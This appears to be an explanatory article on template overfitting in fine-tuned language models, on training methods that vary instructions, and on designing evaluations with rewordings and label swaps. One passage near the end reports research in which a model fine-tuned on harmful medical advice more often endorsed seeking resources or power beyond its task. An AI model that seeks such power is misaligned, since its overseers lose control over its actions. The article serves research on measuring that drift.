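Lin and colleagues also trained the models on written-out reasoning (chain of thought). Another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the reasoning for the training problems, and they kept only the examples that reached the correct answer.

Training on examples with reasoning greatly reduced the old-meaning scores, even with a fixed instruction. In General Points, both models handled the new card values almost as well as the old. In Sokoban, they improved much less, and Llama still used the old names fairly often, scoring 0.32 by the old meaning. Reasoning helps possibly because it lets a model choose a move first and then look up its name, whereas a model trained on answers alone goes straight from the board to a familiar word. But the two kinds of training data also came from different sources, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

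Reinforcement learning on one template has the same limitation as supervised fine-tuning, because the rewards depend only on what the model does under that template. Yet it produced much better results than supervised fine-tuning on answers alone. Reasoning may explain much of the difference. The models got almost no rewards without some prior training, so Lin and colleagues first gave them ten steps of supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning had no consistent advantage over supervised models that also learned from reasoning. In Sokoban, Qwen did better with the mixed symbols (0.55 against 0.22) but worse with numbers, and Llama did worse on all three remappings. In General Points, both models did slightly worse with the new card values.

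Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could not restore performance under a new rule once supervised fine-tuning had gone too far. The model kept returning to the training rule, which makes sense because a model that already succeeds under that rule gains no extra reward by responding differently.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether penalizing changes to a model's weights would preserve its ability to follow new names. With the strongest penalty, Llama's success on the Sokoban remappings rose from zero to between 0.48 and 0.67, and its old-meaning score fell from 0.83 to zero. But its success with the original names also fell, from 0.92 to 0.77. These results support the view that the starting model could already use the stated names and that training without the penalty overrode this ability.

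### When supervised fine-tuning carries over to other tasks

Other replies to Chu and colleagues test whether training on mathematics improves other kinds of reasoning. This is a different question from whether a model follows a changed instruction, but the results show how much the outcome of supervised fine-tuning depends on the data, the length of training and the starting model.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored below its original 64.2 percent on IFEval, a test of instruction following. After eight passes, it scored 68.9 percent. Many of the other tests showed the same dip and recovery. Performance fell again under a more aggressive schedule, with twice as many passes and a higher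 learning rate that was never reduced.

Longer training therefore helped here, whereas it destroyed validity in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because Ren and colleagues started from models without instruction tuning, which had less instruction-following ability to lose. Long reasoning also takes more training to learn than a one-word move, and IFEval's requirements do not contradict any rule from the mathematics problems.

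The answers in the training data also made a large difference. When Ren and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept the final step-by-step solutions, the IFEval score rose to 71.7 percent. When the solutions to the same problems were human-written and of mixed quality, it fell to 52.8 percent. Reasoning helped Lin and colleagues' models follow new rules but slightly reduced Ren and colleagues' gain on IFEval, so it does not improve instruction following in every case. Model size also mattered, as the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test.

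Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that comparisons often give reinforcement learning more data. In their setup, reinforcement learning produced eight solutions per problem, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning used one. When they matched the total number of solutions, about 138,000, supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning on general reasoning. It did better when trained on a suitable mixture of solutions from two models.

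Some of the apparent differences in reasoning in the study may come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on a stronger model's solutions scored 1.1 percent, far below the roughly 10 percent expected from guessing. Poor reasoning alone would not produce such a low score, so the scoring program probably could not read many of the model's answers.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, reports similarly mixed results from combining the two methods. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps in some studies and harms in others, and early fine-tuning checkpoints can be better starting points for reinforcement learning than later ones. The slogan that supervised fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises is too broad and obscures the role of the fixed instruction.

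### Failures under harmless changes

Models trained with reinforcement learning can also be over-sensitive to their training template. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained models to do household tasks in a text-based game. Each prompt gave the goal, the possible actions, a description of the room and a list of what the player was carrying. They trained the models on one prompt format and tested them on three others that gave the same information but changed the order, added tags or turned the list into ordinary prose.

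| Model | Training format | New order | Tags | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Flan-T5 2.7B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

*Success rates from Aissi and colleagues.*

Most of what the models had learned still carried over to other formats. Training a Flan-T5 model with 780 million parameters on one format raised its average success across the four formats from 0.38 to 0.83. It also made the model sensitive to format, since its success rates differed significantly between formats after training but not before. A smaller model with 78 million parameters was already sensitive before training.

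Aissi and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the models' internal vectors for different prompts. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the 780-million-parameter model, prompts that described different situations in the same format had an average similarity of 0.998. Prompts that described the same situation in different formats had a similarity of only 0.469. The vectors therefore reflected a prompt's wording and layout much more than its meaning.

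They take this grouping of internal vectors by format as further evidence that the models overfit to the training prompt. However, the grouping was almost the same before training, so training on one format did not create it. It also remained after training on all four formats, even though that training made success rates similar across formats. A model can evidently perform consistently while its internal vectors still differ by format. The grouping may make over-sensitivity possible, but it does not explain why one trained model has the problem and another does not.

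Broadly tuned models can also depend on a familiar form of answer. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 requests for explanations, advice and comparisons. They then added one of eight small restrictions, such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". A judge model compared the answers with and without the restriction side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic.

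| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8% | −26% |
| Mistral 7B | −11% | −17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7% | −48% |

*Average change in the thoroughness rating under the restrictions, from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues.*

Across seven instruction-tuned models, the losses ranged from 17 to 48 percent. Llama 3.3 70B lost 35 percent, more than its 8-billion-parameter relative. Ten human raters also found clear losses in the three models they assessed. In a separate check, the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the originals.

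The models were usually able to write a fuller answer. When Llama answered freely and then rewrote its text to obey the restriction, the rewrite was 96 percent as long as the original, compared with 49 percent when it received the restriction with the question. For Qwen, the figures were 59 and 13 percent, so it had more trouble with the restriction itself, particularly the ban on commas.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning ties a model's ability to a narrow set of response templates. In one test that supports this especially well, they forbade only a conversational opening such as "Certainly!", and Qwen's answers shrank from 448 to 113 words on average. The model may have learned to start long answers in a particular way and switched to short ones when it couldn't start that way.

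Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues note that the restrictions add a requirement, so they are not rewordings. A ban on commas makes an answer with commas incorrect, but it does not ask for less information, so the loss of content is an unwanted reaction much like over-sensitivity. This loss also differs from the failures in Sokoban, where the instruction was fixed. These models had seen many instructions in training, but the style of the answers was apparently narrow.

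The contrast between base and tuned models is large for Qwen, but its size does not measure the effect of instruction tuning alone. The base models' unrestricted answers were less thorough, with average ratings of about 6 out of 10 compared with 8 to 9 for the tuned models, so their ratings had less room to fall. A small change is also a good sign only if the model obeyed the restriction, since a model that ignored it would barely change its answer.

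### The missing test of both errors

No experiment described here shows that training on one template makes the same model both ignore reversals and react to rewordings. Lin and colleagues tested remappings, and Aissi and colleagues tested changes of format. Choi compared models before and after narrow training, but tested them only with paraphrases. Nguyen came closer by testing models trained only on paraphrases, and the results suggest that these models ignore reversals but don't react much to rewordings.

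The two errors might therefore be alternative outcomes of the same training, as in the invented model with two links, or they might often occur together. The loss allows both. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to test the same model on reworded and reversed instructions before training and at several points during it.

A model that ignores a new instruction may have missed the change, or it may have registered the change without acting on it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found the second pattern in robot controllers. When the command changed but the scene stayed the same, the controllers' internal states still encoded the new target and the command affected their predicted actions, but the robots often failed to go to the new target. It is unknown whether the same is true of the Sokoban models, because an old-meaning score records only the final answer.

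## Training for stability under rewording and change under reversal

Training on one fixed template doesn't determine how a model will respond to other instructions, so an obvious remedy is to vary the instruction. Developers can teach a model to keep its answer under rewording by pairing each input with several wordings of the same request and leaving the answer unchanged. They can also teach it to respond to changes in the request by pairing the input with different requests and working out the correct answer for each.

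### What paraphrases alone reward

If developers train the relevance model on ten wordings of its instruction, each passage has the same correct label under all ten. The model could reach the lowest possible loss by recognising that the wordings mean the same thing, but it could do equally well by judging relevance regardless of the instruction. As with a single template, the instruction does not help predict the label. Paraphrases may even encourage the model to ignore the instruction, because any change in output caused by the wording now raises the loss.

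This is an argument about what the loss permits, not an experimental finding. A pretrained model may still respond to new requests, and in instruction tuning on many tasks, it may also need to use the instruction to distinguish between them.

Changed requests in the training data penalize a model for ignoring the instruction. If half of the examples reverse the instruction, a model that ignores it can do no better than assign each label a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69 per answer. If one example in ten is reversed, the lowest loss such a model can reach is 0.33. A model that uses the instruction can get close to zero in both cases. The varied move names in Sokoban worked the same way.

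Chen and colleagues found that training BERT to ignore synonyms also made it overlook more antonyms. This is the closest evidence for the argument, but it comes from editing inputs rather than instructions. The studies of paraphrase training below did not reverse any instructions, so they report no flip rates.

### Rotating the prompt

Prompt-agnostic fine-tuning (PAFT) changes the prompt during task-specific training, drawing a new one at random every few steps and putting the next examples into it. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write prompts for each task, then used 400 for training and kept 50 for testing. They applied the method to Llama 3 8B on tests of reasoning and reading comprehension.

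| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across 50 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 8.4 |
| One human-written prompt | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| One prompt chosen by an automatic search | 83.3 | 3.6 |
| PAFT, new prompt every four steps | 87.5 | 1.3 |

*Averages over five test sets, from Wei and colleagues.*

The last row uses PAFT's default setting. The main published results use different rotation intervals for different test sets, but this makes little difference to accuracy. About ten training prompts usually gave most of the benefit.

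Wei and colleagues conclude that rotation makes a model learn the task rather than a particular prompt. The results are consistent with this, but all 50 test prompts asked for the task the model had practised, so the results don't rule out that the model ignores the prompt. The same ten models also wrote both the training and test prompts, so prompts written by people might cause more variation.

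### Penalties for disagreement

PAFT leaves the loss unchanged. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, added a penalty for giving different predictions to two versions of a prompt. Their method, PPCL, trains a model to interpret requests to a voice assistant. For "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to identify the intent, setting an alarm, and the details, a time and a date. They paired each request with a version that used synonyms, a paraphrase or similar-sounding words. The loss is

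$$\lambda_1\,\text{loss}_{\text{original}}+\lambda_2\,\text{loss}_{\text{altered}}+\lambda_3\,\text{JS}(p,q)$$

where the λs are weights and *p* and *q* are the model's output probabilities for the two versions. The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one version and 0.6 for the other, the penalty is 0.063 before weighting. The penalty is zero whenever the probabilities match, even if both are wrong, so the first two terms are needed to keep the model accurate.

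PPCL recovered an average of 59 percent of the performance lost on intents when requests were altered, and 69 percent of that lost on details. It needed only a tenth as many altered examples as adding them to the training data did. However, Qiang and colleagues altered only the user's request, which is the input here, and not the instruction. Sun and colleagues used a similar penalty for reworded instructions. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains a model without correct answers, by pulling its predictions for different prompts towards the answer on which most of them confidently agree. Such training could therefore also make a shared mistake more consistent.

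Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, compared the model's internal vectors instead of its outputs. Their method, CoIN, adds this term to the usual loss:

$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

The vector *h* represents an example, *h*⁺ the same example with a reworded instruction, and each *h*ⱼ⁻ an example whose vector should differ from *h*. The function sim is cosine similarity, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Training makes *h* more similar to *h*⁺ and less similar to each *h*ⱼ⁻.

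For the examples that should look different, CoIN keeps the instruction and changes the input and answer. Examples from other tasks taught the model little because they were already far apart. But CoIN never contrasts two instructions that call for different answers to the same input. If a model's vectors did not depend on the instruction at all, *h* and *h*⁺ would be identical and the other vectors could still differ, so the model would satisfy the added term.

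Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca, a broadly tuned model, on 25 datasets and tested it on ten datasets with new instructions. Some of these instructions contained typing errors, substituted words, random strings or paraphrases, all meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. CoIN raised average accuracy by 2.5 percent compared with ordinary further training on the same data.

### Variance of the average and variance per example

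Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, as in Hua and colleagues' experiments. Suppose three models answer four questions under two phrasings, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | Right under phrasing A | Right under phrasing B | Variance of the two averages | Average variance per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps its errors | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
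| Has a weak phrasing | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Stable | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first model answers half of the questions correctly under each phrasing, but rewording any question changes whether its answer is correct. A user of the second model could avoid phrasing B, but choosing one phrasing over the other would not help with the first model, because each works for a different half of the questions.

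Frederic Sadrieh's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, estimates how much of the variation is of the first kind. It compares the gap between the best and worst phrasing's average scores with the average gap on individual examples:

$$\text{interaction share}=1-\frac{\text{gap between averages}}{\text{average gap per example}}$$

The share is 100 percent for the model that swaps its errors and 0 percent for the one with a weak phrasing. Across four trained models and 11 test datasets, it averaged 54 percent. It exceeded 70 percent on WiC, a test of word meanings, but was about 15 percent on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly everything. These are shares of best-to-worst gaps, not of statistical variance.

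### Conflicting gradients

Sadrieh then looked for a cause in the gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each trainable parameter to reduce the loss. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradients from at least two phrasings of the same examples had opposite directions for 57 percent of parameters. Averaging the gradients across phrasings reduced their size by about a fifth.

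The gradients for the five phrasings mostly agreed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. Although 57 percent of parameters showed a conflict, about 94 percent would have done so if the gradients had been unrelated.

Prompt-TIES, one of two methods in the thesis, reduces the conflict in three steps. It discards the smallest 20 percent of each phrasing's gradient values, chooses the sign with the greater total magnitude for each parameter, and averages only the values with that sign. If three phrasings give a parameter the values 4, 2 and −3, the ordinary average is 1, but Prompt-TIES uses 3. The other method, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random.

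Sadrieh compared these methods with earlier ones by training four base models on dozens of datasets, each with several human-written templates, and testing them on unseen tasks. This was broad instruction tuning, unlike the training in PAFT and PPCL. Sadrieh fully fine-tuned the two smaller models and used low-rank adapters for the two larger ones.

| Training method | Llama 1B | Qwen 0.6B | Llama 8B | Qwen 8B |
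|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 48.1 / 0.149 | 52.1 / 0.133 | 63.8 / 0.036 | 58.5 / 0.033 |
| All templates, random order | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| One template at a time, as in PAFT | 54.0 / 0.115 | 53.9 / 0.124 | 64.9 / 0.029 | 58.0 / 0.033 |
| All templates of an example together | 50.4 / 0.119 | 54.7 / 0.111 | 64.0 / 0.034 | 56.1 / 0.034 |
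| PPCL | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| CoIN | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |

*Average ROUGE-L score from 0 to 100, then average variance per example, from Sadrieh. The variance excludes examples that a model never got right.*

Prompt-TIES nearly halved the variance per example in the two fully fine-tuned models. It lowered the variance much less in the adapter models, and not at all in Qwen 8B. Simply mixing all the templates gave the highest score in three of the four models, but did not reliably lower the variance. PPCL had the lowest variance in Llama 8B and the highest in both Qwen models. Part of the advantage over training with a single template may come from longer training, because models trained with several templates saw each example several times.

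The main result depends heavily on the scoring method. The variances in the table come from generated text. Under likelihood scoring, Qwen 0.6B's variance was 0.064 when trained on all templates of an example together and 0.063 with Prompt-TIES. Llama 1B's was 0.170 and 0.151. Sadrieh prefers generated text because likelihood scoring can hide changes in what a model would write, which is a good reason to report both. Still, the small differences under likelihood scoring suggest that Prompt-TIES affected the written answers more than the models' preferences among the options.

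Lower variance also does not necessarily mean more correct answers. In a sample of six difficult questions, Prompt-TIES made Llama 1B give the same answer under every phrasing on four, but one of those four answers was wrong. An example that a model always gets wrong is left out of the variance calculation, so becoming consistently wrong lowers the measured variance.

Sadrieh also examined why the two added losses did not help more. PPCL made the Llama models' output probabilities more consistent on the training tasks but not on new ones. CoIN compares vectors taken after the model has read the correct answer. It separated those vectors well, perhaps because the answer made them easy to tell apart, but had much less effect on vectors taken at the end of the prompt. Moving CoIN's loss to the end of the prompt separated the vectors there as intended but improved neither accuracy nor variance.

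### Training on damaged instructions

Alajrami and colleagues varied the instructions more crudely, using six kinds of edit to damage anywhere from none to all of the training instructions. The gains were small and uneven. After training on intact instructions, Qwen-2.5 7B scored 50.6 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, when the test instructions were damaged. Training with half of the instructions damaged raised this to 54.8 percent. But the model had scored 54.9 percent before either kind of training, so training on damaged instructions seems to have prevented a loss rather than added an ability. For Llama-3.1 8B, it changed the score by only 0.3 points.

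The mathematics results are hard to interpret. Qwen's accuracy fell from 80.6 to 12.6 percent when a quarter of the test instructions were damaged, but only to 44.6 percent when all of them were damaged.

Some of these edits also changed the request while the reference answer stayed the same. One instruction asked for a shorter, easier version of a paragraph, and the damaged version replaced "shorter" with "new". A model trained on that pair learns to shorten text even when the instruction doesn't ask for it. Such training may help models handle careless typing, but it can also reward them for ignoring edits that change the request.

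### Changing the rules and recomputing the answer

Training on changed requests suits safety filters because their operators often revise the rules. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that image filters fine-tuned under one policy did much worse under others and often lost basic instruction-following ability. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model when its verdict matched the label implied by the policy in the prompt.

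In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to a filter for text and images. They showed the model each item under different sets of rules and recomputed the correct label for each set. The invented example below is a licensed dealer's advertisement for a hunting rifle.

| Rules in the prompt | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Full list, including a ban on weapon sales | Unsafe |
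| Part of the list, without that ban | Safe |
| The weapons ban alone | Unsafe |
| A ban on nudity alone | Safe |
| The weapons ban in different words | Unsafe |
| The weapons ban, with an exemption for licensed dealers | Safe |

The reworded ban teaches the model to keep its answer, while the missing ban and the exemption teach it to change its answer. Training uses both because the model could otherwise learn a new shortcut. If every exemption had the same wording, the model could answer "safe" whenever those words appeared. Bai and colleagues also varied the rules' order, titles and level of detail, and wrote rules that were not in the original list. Other models checked that each recomputed label agreed with the rules.

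They tested SingGuard on items whose correct label either changed or stayed the same under the rules in the prompt.

| Original label → correct label | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, direct answer | SingGuard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
| Safe → safe | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Average | 64.65 | 71.95 | 74.15 |

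*Accuracy in percent, from Bai and colleagues. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model.*

SingGuard's verdicts depended more on the rules in the prompt than Qwen's did, so its better results when the correct label was "unsafe" did not come only from being stricter. Among items originally labelled unsafe, SingGuard with reasoning flagged 75.8 percent when a rule covered them and 27.8 percent when none did, a difference of 48 points, compared with 26 points for Qwen. Among items originally labelled safe, the difference was 49 points for SingGuard and 32 for Qwen. SingGuard did slightly worse than Qwen when the correct label was "safe", flagging slightly more items that no rule covered.

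SingGuard's improvement was in enforcing rules. It did no better than Qwen when the correct label changed from unsafe to safe, a change much like the one in the rule-removal test that DynaGuard often failed. Both versions of SingGuard were trained on such changes, so recomputed labels did not solve this part of the problem.

Bai and colleagues compared training stages and reasoning modes but did not train a version of SingGuard without the recomputed labels, so the labels' contribution to the overall gain is unknown. SingGuard's training also included about three million examples, written-out reasoning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning alone brought average accuracy to 70.9 percent, and a general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 70.85 percent by reasoning before it answered.

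## Designing a test that tells task understanding from template fitting

Varied training data may teach a model to use its instruction, but only a test can show whether it did. The test has to combine rewordings with reversals and control for other reasons an answer might change or stay the same.

The example in this section is the relevance judge, and all its results are invented. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a broadly tuned model on 10,000 query-passage pairs, always with the same instruction. The judge now labels clear cases well, and the company wants to know whether it can change the instruction without retraining.

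### Stating the claim

"The judge understands its instructions" is too vague to test. A testable claim must specify the items and the edits, such as that on clear-cut pairs from the company's search logs, the judge chooses labels according to the meanings the prompt gives them, even when the prompt is reworded or its labels are swapped. The rival claim, template fitting, is that the judge turns passages into labels regardless of what the prompt says. Under either claim, the judge's answers should stay the same when the prompt is reworded. The label swap is the more important part of the test because the judge should switch its answers if it follows the prompt and keep them if it is template fitting.

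The evaluator should decide in advance which results would support each claim. In this test, a flip rate above 80 percent will count as following the instruction, a rate below 20 percent as template fitting, and anything between as mixed. Without thresholds set in advance, the evaluator could easily interpret a middling result too favorably.

Researchers should also specify whether their claim covers only the instructions tested or also others that users might write. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI 800-3 (2026) draws a similar distinction between accuracy on a particular benchmark and accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the wider claim to prompts as well as items, which makes the margin of error larger.

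### Writing rewordings and checking them

Rewordings test for over-sensitivity. The main danger is blaming the model for a changed answer when the request itself has changed.

A language model can draft rewordings quickly, but simple automatic checks miss many faults. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had one model reword science questions and another answer them. His program rejected a rewording if it was empty, unchanged or much shorter than the original. Accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower on the reworded questions. When he read some of them, he found that the model had added or left out information, so faulty rewordings may explain part of the drop.

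Similarity scores are not a reliable check either. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) replaced medical terms with whichever candidate synonym had the highest similarity score. One of his examples replaces "auscultation" with "stethoscope", an examination with the instrument used for it. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions of grading models. The versions had an average similarity of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, but the score did not predict how well a model's grades agreed between two versions. A label swap might even score high enough to pass as a paraphrase, since the two instructions share nearly all their words.

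*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter filter. One language model checked that each reworded question asked for exactly the same information, and a second checked that the original and the rewording each implied the other. Both directions are needed because "fully answers the query" implies "answers the query", but "answers the query" doesn't imply "fully answers the query". People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the filter on 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the dataset. An error rate of a few percent matters little if a model changes its answer on a fifth of the questions, but it could account for all the changed answers if the model changes only 3 percent.

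Instructions are easier to check than inputs because a test needs only a few of them. But the evaluator uses each one on every item, so a single faulty instruction can distort hundreds of answers. People should therefore check them all. Subasic and colleagues asked people whether two instructions required the same evaluation task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. One pair used the criteria "understandable" and "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but intelligible reply meets the first and arguably fails the second. It is better to ask whether any input should get a different answer under the two instructions.

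For the relevance judge, the evaluator drafts 14 rewordings. Small groups of people each use one rewording to label the same 30 borderline passages, such as ones that answer half of the query. Clear passages would get the same label even under a stricter criterion. Two more groups use the original instruction, and the difference between their labels shows how much people disagree when the wording is the same. Four rewordings, including "contains a complete answer" and "would help someone who asked this", shift the labels by more than that difference. The evaluator discards these four and keeps the other ten.

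Explicit limits on the drafting model also help. The paraphrasing prompt in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) forbids negations, and *Say It Another Way* (2025) forbids synonyms when only the prepositions are supposed to change. Messing recommends keeping the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same across variants. In Kamal and colleagues' experiments, changes to layout or option order affected answers much more than rewording did, so these changes should be grouped and reported separately.

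### Writing reversals and remappings

Reversals test for over-insensitivity. The evaluator writes five instructions that swap the labels without using the word "not". One reads: "In this task, the labels have the opposite of their usual meanings. Write 'Irrelevant' for a passage that answers the query and 'Relevant' for one that leaves it unanswered." The opening sentence makes clear that the swap is deliberate.

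Three more reversals use negation, as in "Write 'Relevant' if the passage does not answer the query." A model that follows the reversals without negation but fails on these has trouble with negation, and a test that used only negated instructions would wrongly suggest that the model ignores instructions. The renumbered rating scales of Kim and colleagues also needed no negation. The last two instructions in the set are remappings, which ask for "1" and "2" instead of the usual labels.

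A program can work out the new correct answers from the human labels. A complete swap changes the correct answer on every item, but a new criterion, such as writing "Relevant" only when the passage mentions a price, may leave some answers unchanged. The flip rate should therefore use only items where the trained habit and the new instruction call for different answers.

Items where the two criteria agree are still worth scoring separately. A model that inverted its usual label whenever the prompt looked unfamiliar would get all of them wrong, even though it would be right on every item where the criteria disagree.

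Webson and colleagues chose items that were as easy and unambiguous as possible, so that mistakes would show which task someone was doing rather than how hard it was. The evaluator does the same, selecting 200 query-passage pairs, each with a different query and half with a relevant passage. None of the pairs was in the training data, people agree on all the labels, and every model in the test labels the pairs correctly under the original instruction. When the labels are swapped, a model that keeps its answer is therefore correct under the old instruction, and one that switches is correct under the new one. However, the results apply only to clear cases.

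Using equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant passages also helps to detect a shift towards one label. A model that answered "Irrelevant" to everything after the swap would flip half of its answers without following the new rule, so the evaluator should count flips separately for each original label.

### Adding controls

| Control | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The original instruction, run again | Counting random variation as an effect of the edit |
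| No instruction, and an irrelevant sentence | Assuming that correct answers depend on the instruction |
| The model before fine-tuning | Blaming fine-tuning for an existing fault |
| A second judge, fine-tuned on the same pairs with varied label meanings | Blaming all fine-tuning for the effect of a fixed instruction |
| A plain question about the new rule | Mistaking inability for habit |
| People, if the claim compares the model with people | Expecting more of the model than people can do |

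Random variation can be as large as the effect of rewording. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. With almost no randomness in the output, repeating the same prompt five times gave a kappa of 0.89, and rewording it lowered the average to 0.40. At a temperature of 0.7, which adds more randomness, repeating the same prompt gave 0.39. An evaluator who tested rewordings at that setting without also repeating a prompt could not tell whether rewording or randomness had changed the answers. In Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, results for an unmodified model also differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so it is best to run all the conditions on one server.

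The second fine-tuned judge separates the effect of the fixed instruction from the effects of fine-tuning in general. Kaplan used a similar control to study how training on harmful medical advice affects a model's other behaviour. He compared each model mainly with one fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions, and also with the unmodified model. In the relevance test, the second judge is also a positive control. If a model trained to look up the meaning of its labels still fails the label swap, the test may be faulty.

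To check whether the judge can apply the swapped rule, the evaluator removes the passage, since it could trigger the old habit. The evaluator instead gives the judge the rule, tells it that a passage answers its query, and asks which label to write. If the judge answers correctly here but not when it sees real passages, its failures are probably not due to an inability to apply the rule.

The company can test whether its judge follows a label swap without human results. But to claim that the judge is more or less consistent than a human rater, it needs to give people the same instructions. Subasic and colleagues gave their reworded instructions to ten people, whose ratings agreed more closely than the models' did.

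### Scoring the answers

The evaluator records whether each answer is correct under the new instruction, whether it is correct under the old one, and whether it is a permitted answer. As in the Sokoban experiments, the score under the old instruction distinguishes a model that still answers by the old instruction from one that is confused. The check for permitted answers identifies formatting failures.

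The program that reads the answers needs testing too. Navarro Carranza warns that a program looking for the first capital letter would read "Answer: C" as "A". For the relevance judge, a case-insensitive search for "relevant" would also match "Irrelevant".

The evaluator should use both free generation and likelihood scoring, since the probabilities can show a shift too small to change the judge's answer. For example, on relevant passages where the judge keeps its old answer, the label swap might lower the average probability of "Relevant" from 98 to 77 percent, counting only the two labels, while rewordings change it by less than a point.

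The test should use the same settings as the company. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested. At temperature zero, a judge that gives "Relevant" a probability of 0.6 will always answer "Relevant", which hides its uncertainty. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends reporting such settings because they can change which model ranks higher.

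If the model can reason before answering, the evaluator should test it with and without reasoning, because a test with reasoning alone can miss almost all of an effect. Kaplan fine-tuned one model on medical answers, 75 percent of which were harmful, then asked whether it would seek more resources or power than its task required. The model gave about 1 percentage point fewer acceptable answers than the version trained on correct answers with reasoning, and 30 points fewer without it.

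### How many items

Suppose the first label swap flips 60 of the judge's 200 answers, which is a flip rate of 30 percent. The standard error shows how much this rate would typically vary between random samples of items. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{200}}\approx0.032$$

or 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of about 6 points either way, from 24 to 36 percent. This is precise enough to rule out the 80 percent that the evaluator required for following the instruction. Halving the interval would take four times as many items.

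The formula is less reliable for small samples. If a model flipped none of 20 answers, the formula would give a standard error of zero, although an exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 17 percent for the true rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For 60 flips out of 200, the Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives nearly the same result as the simple formula.

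Items that share a source provide less information than independent ones. If the 200 pairs came from only 20 queries, with ten passages each, the variance would grow by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of passages per query and ρ the correlation between results for the same query. With ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the standard error rises from 3.2 to 5.4 points. The effect can be much larger. In Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different pattern. With ten variants of each of ten patterns, it was 9.2 points. Qiu also found that a small pilot could predict this increase accurately if the calculation matched the way the problems were drawn.

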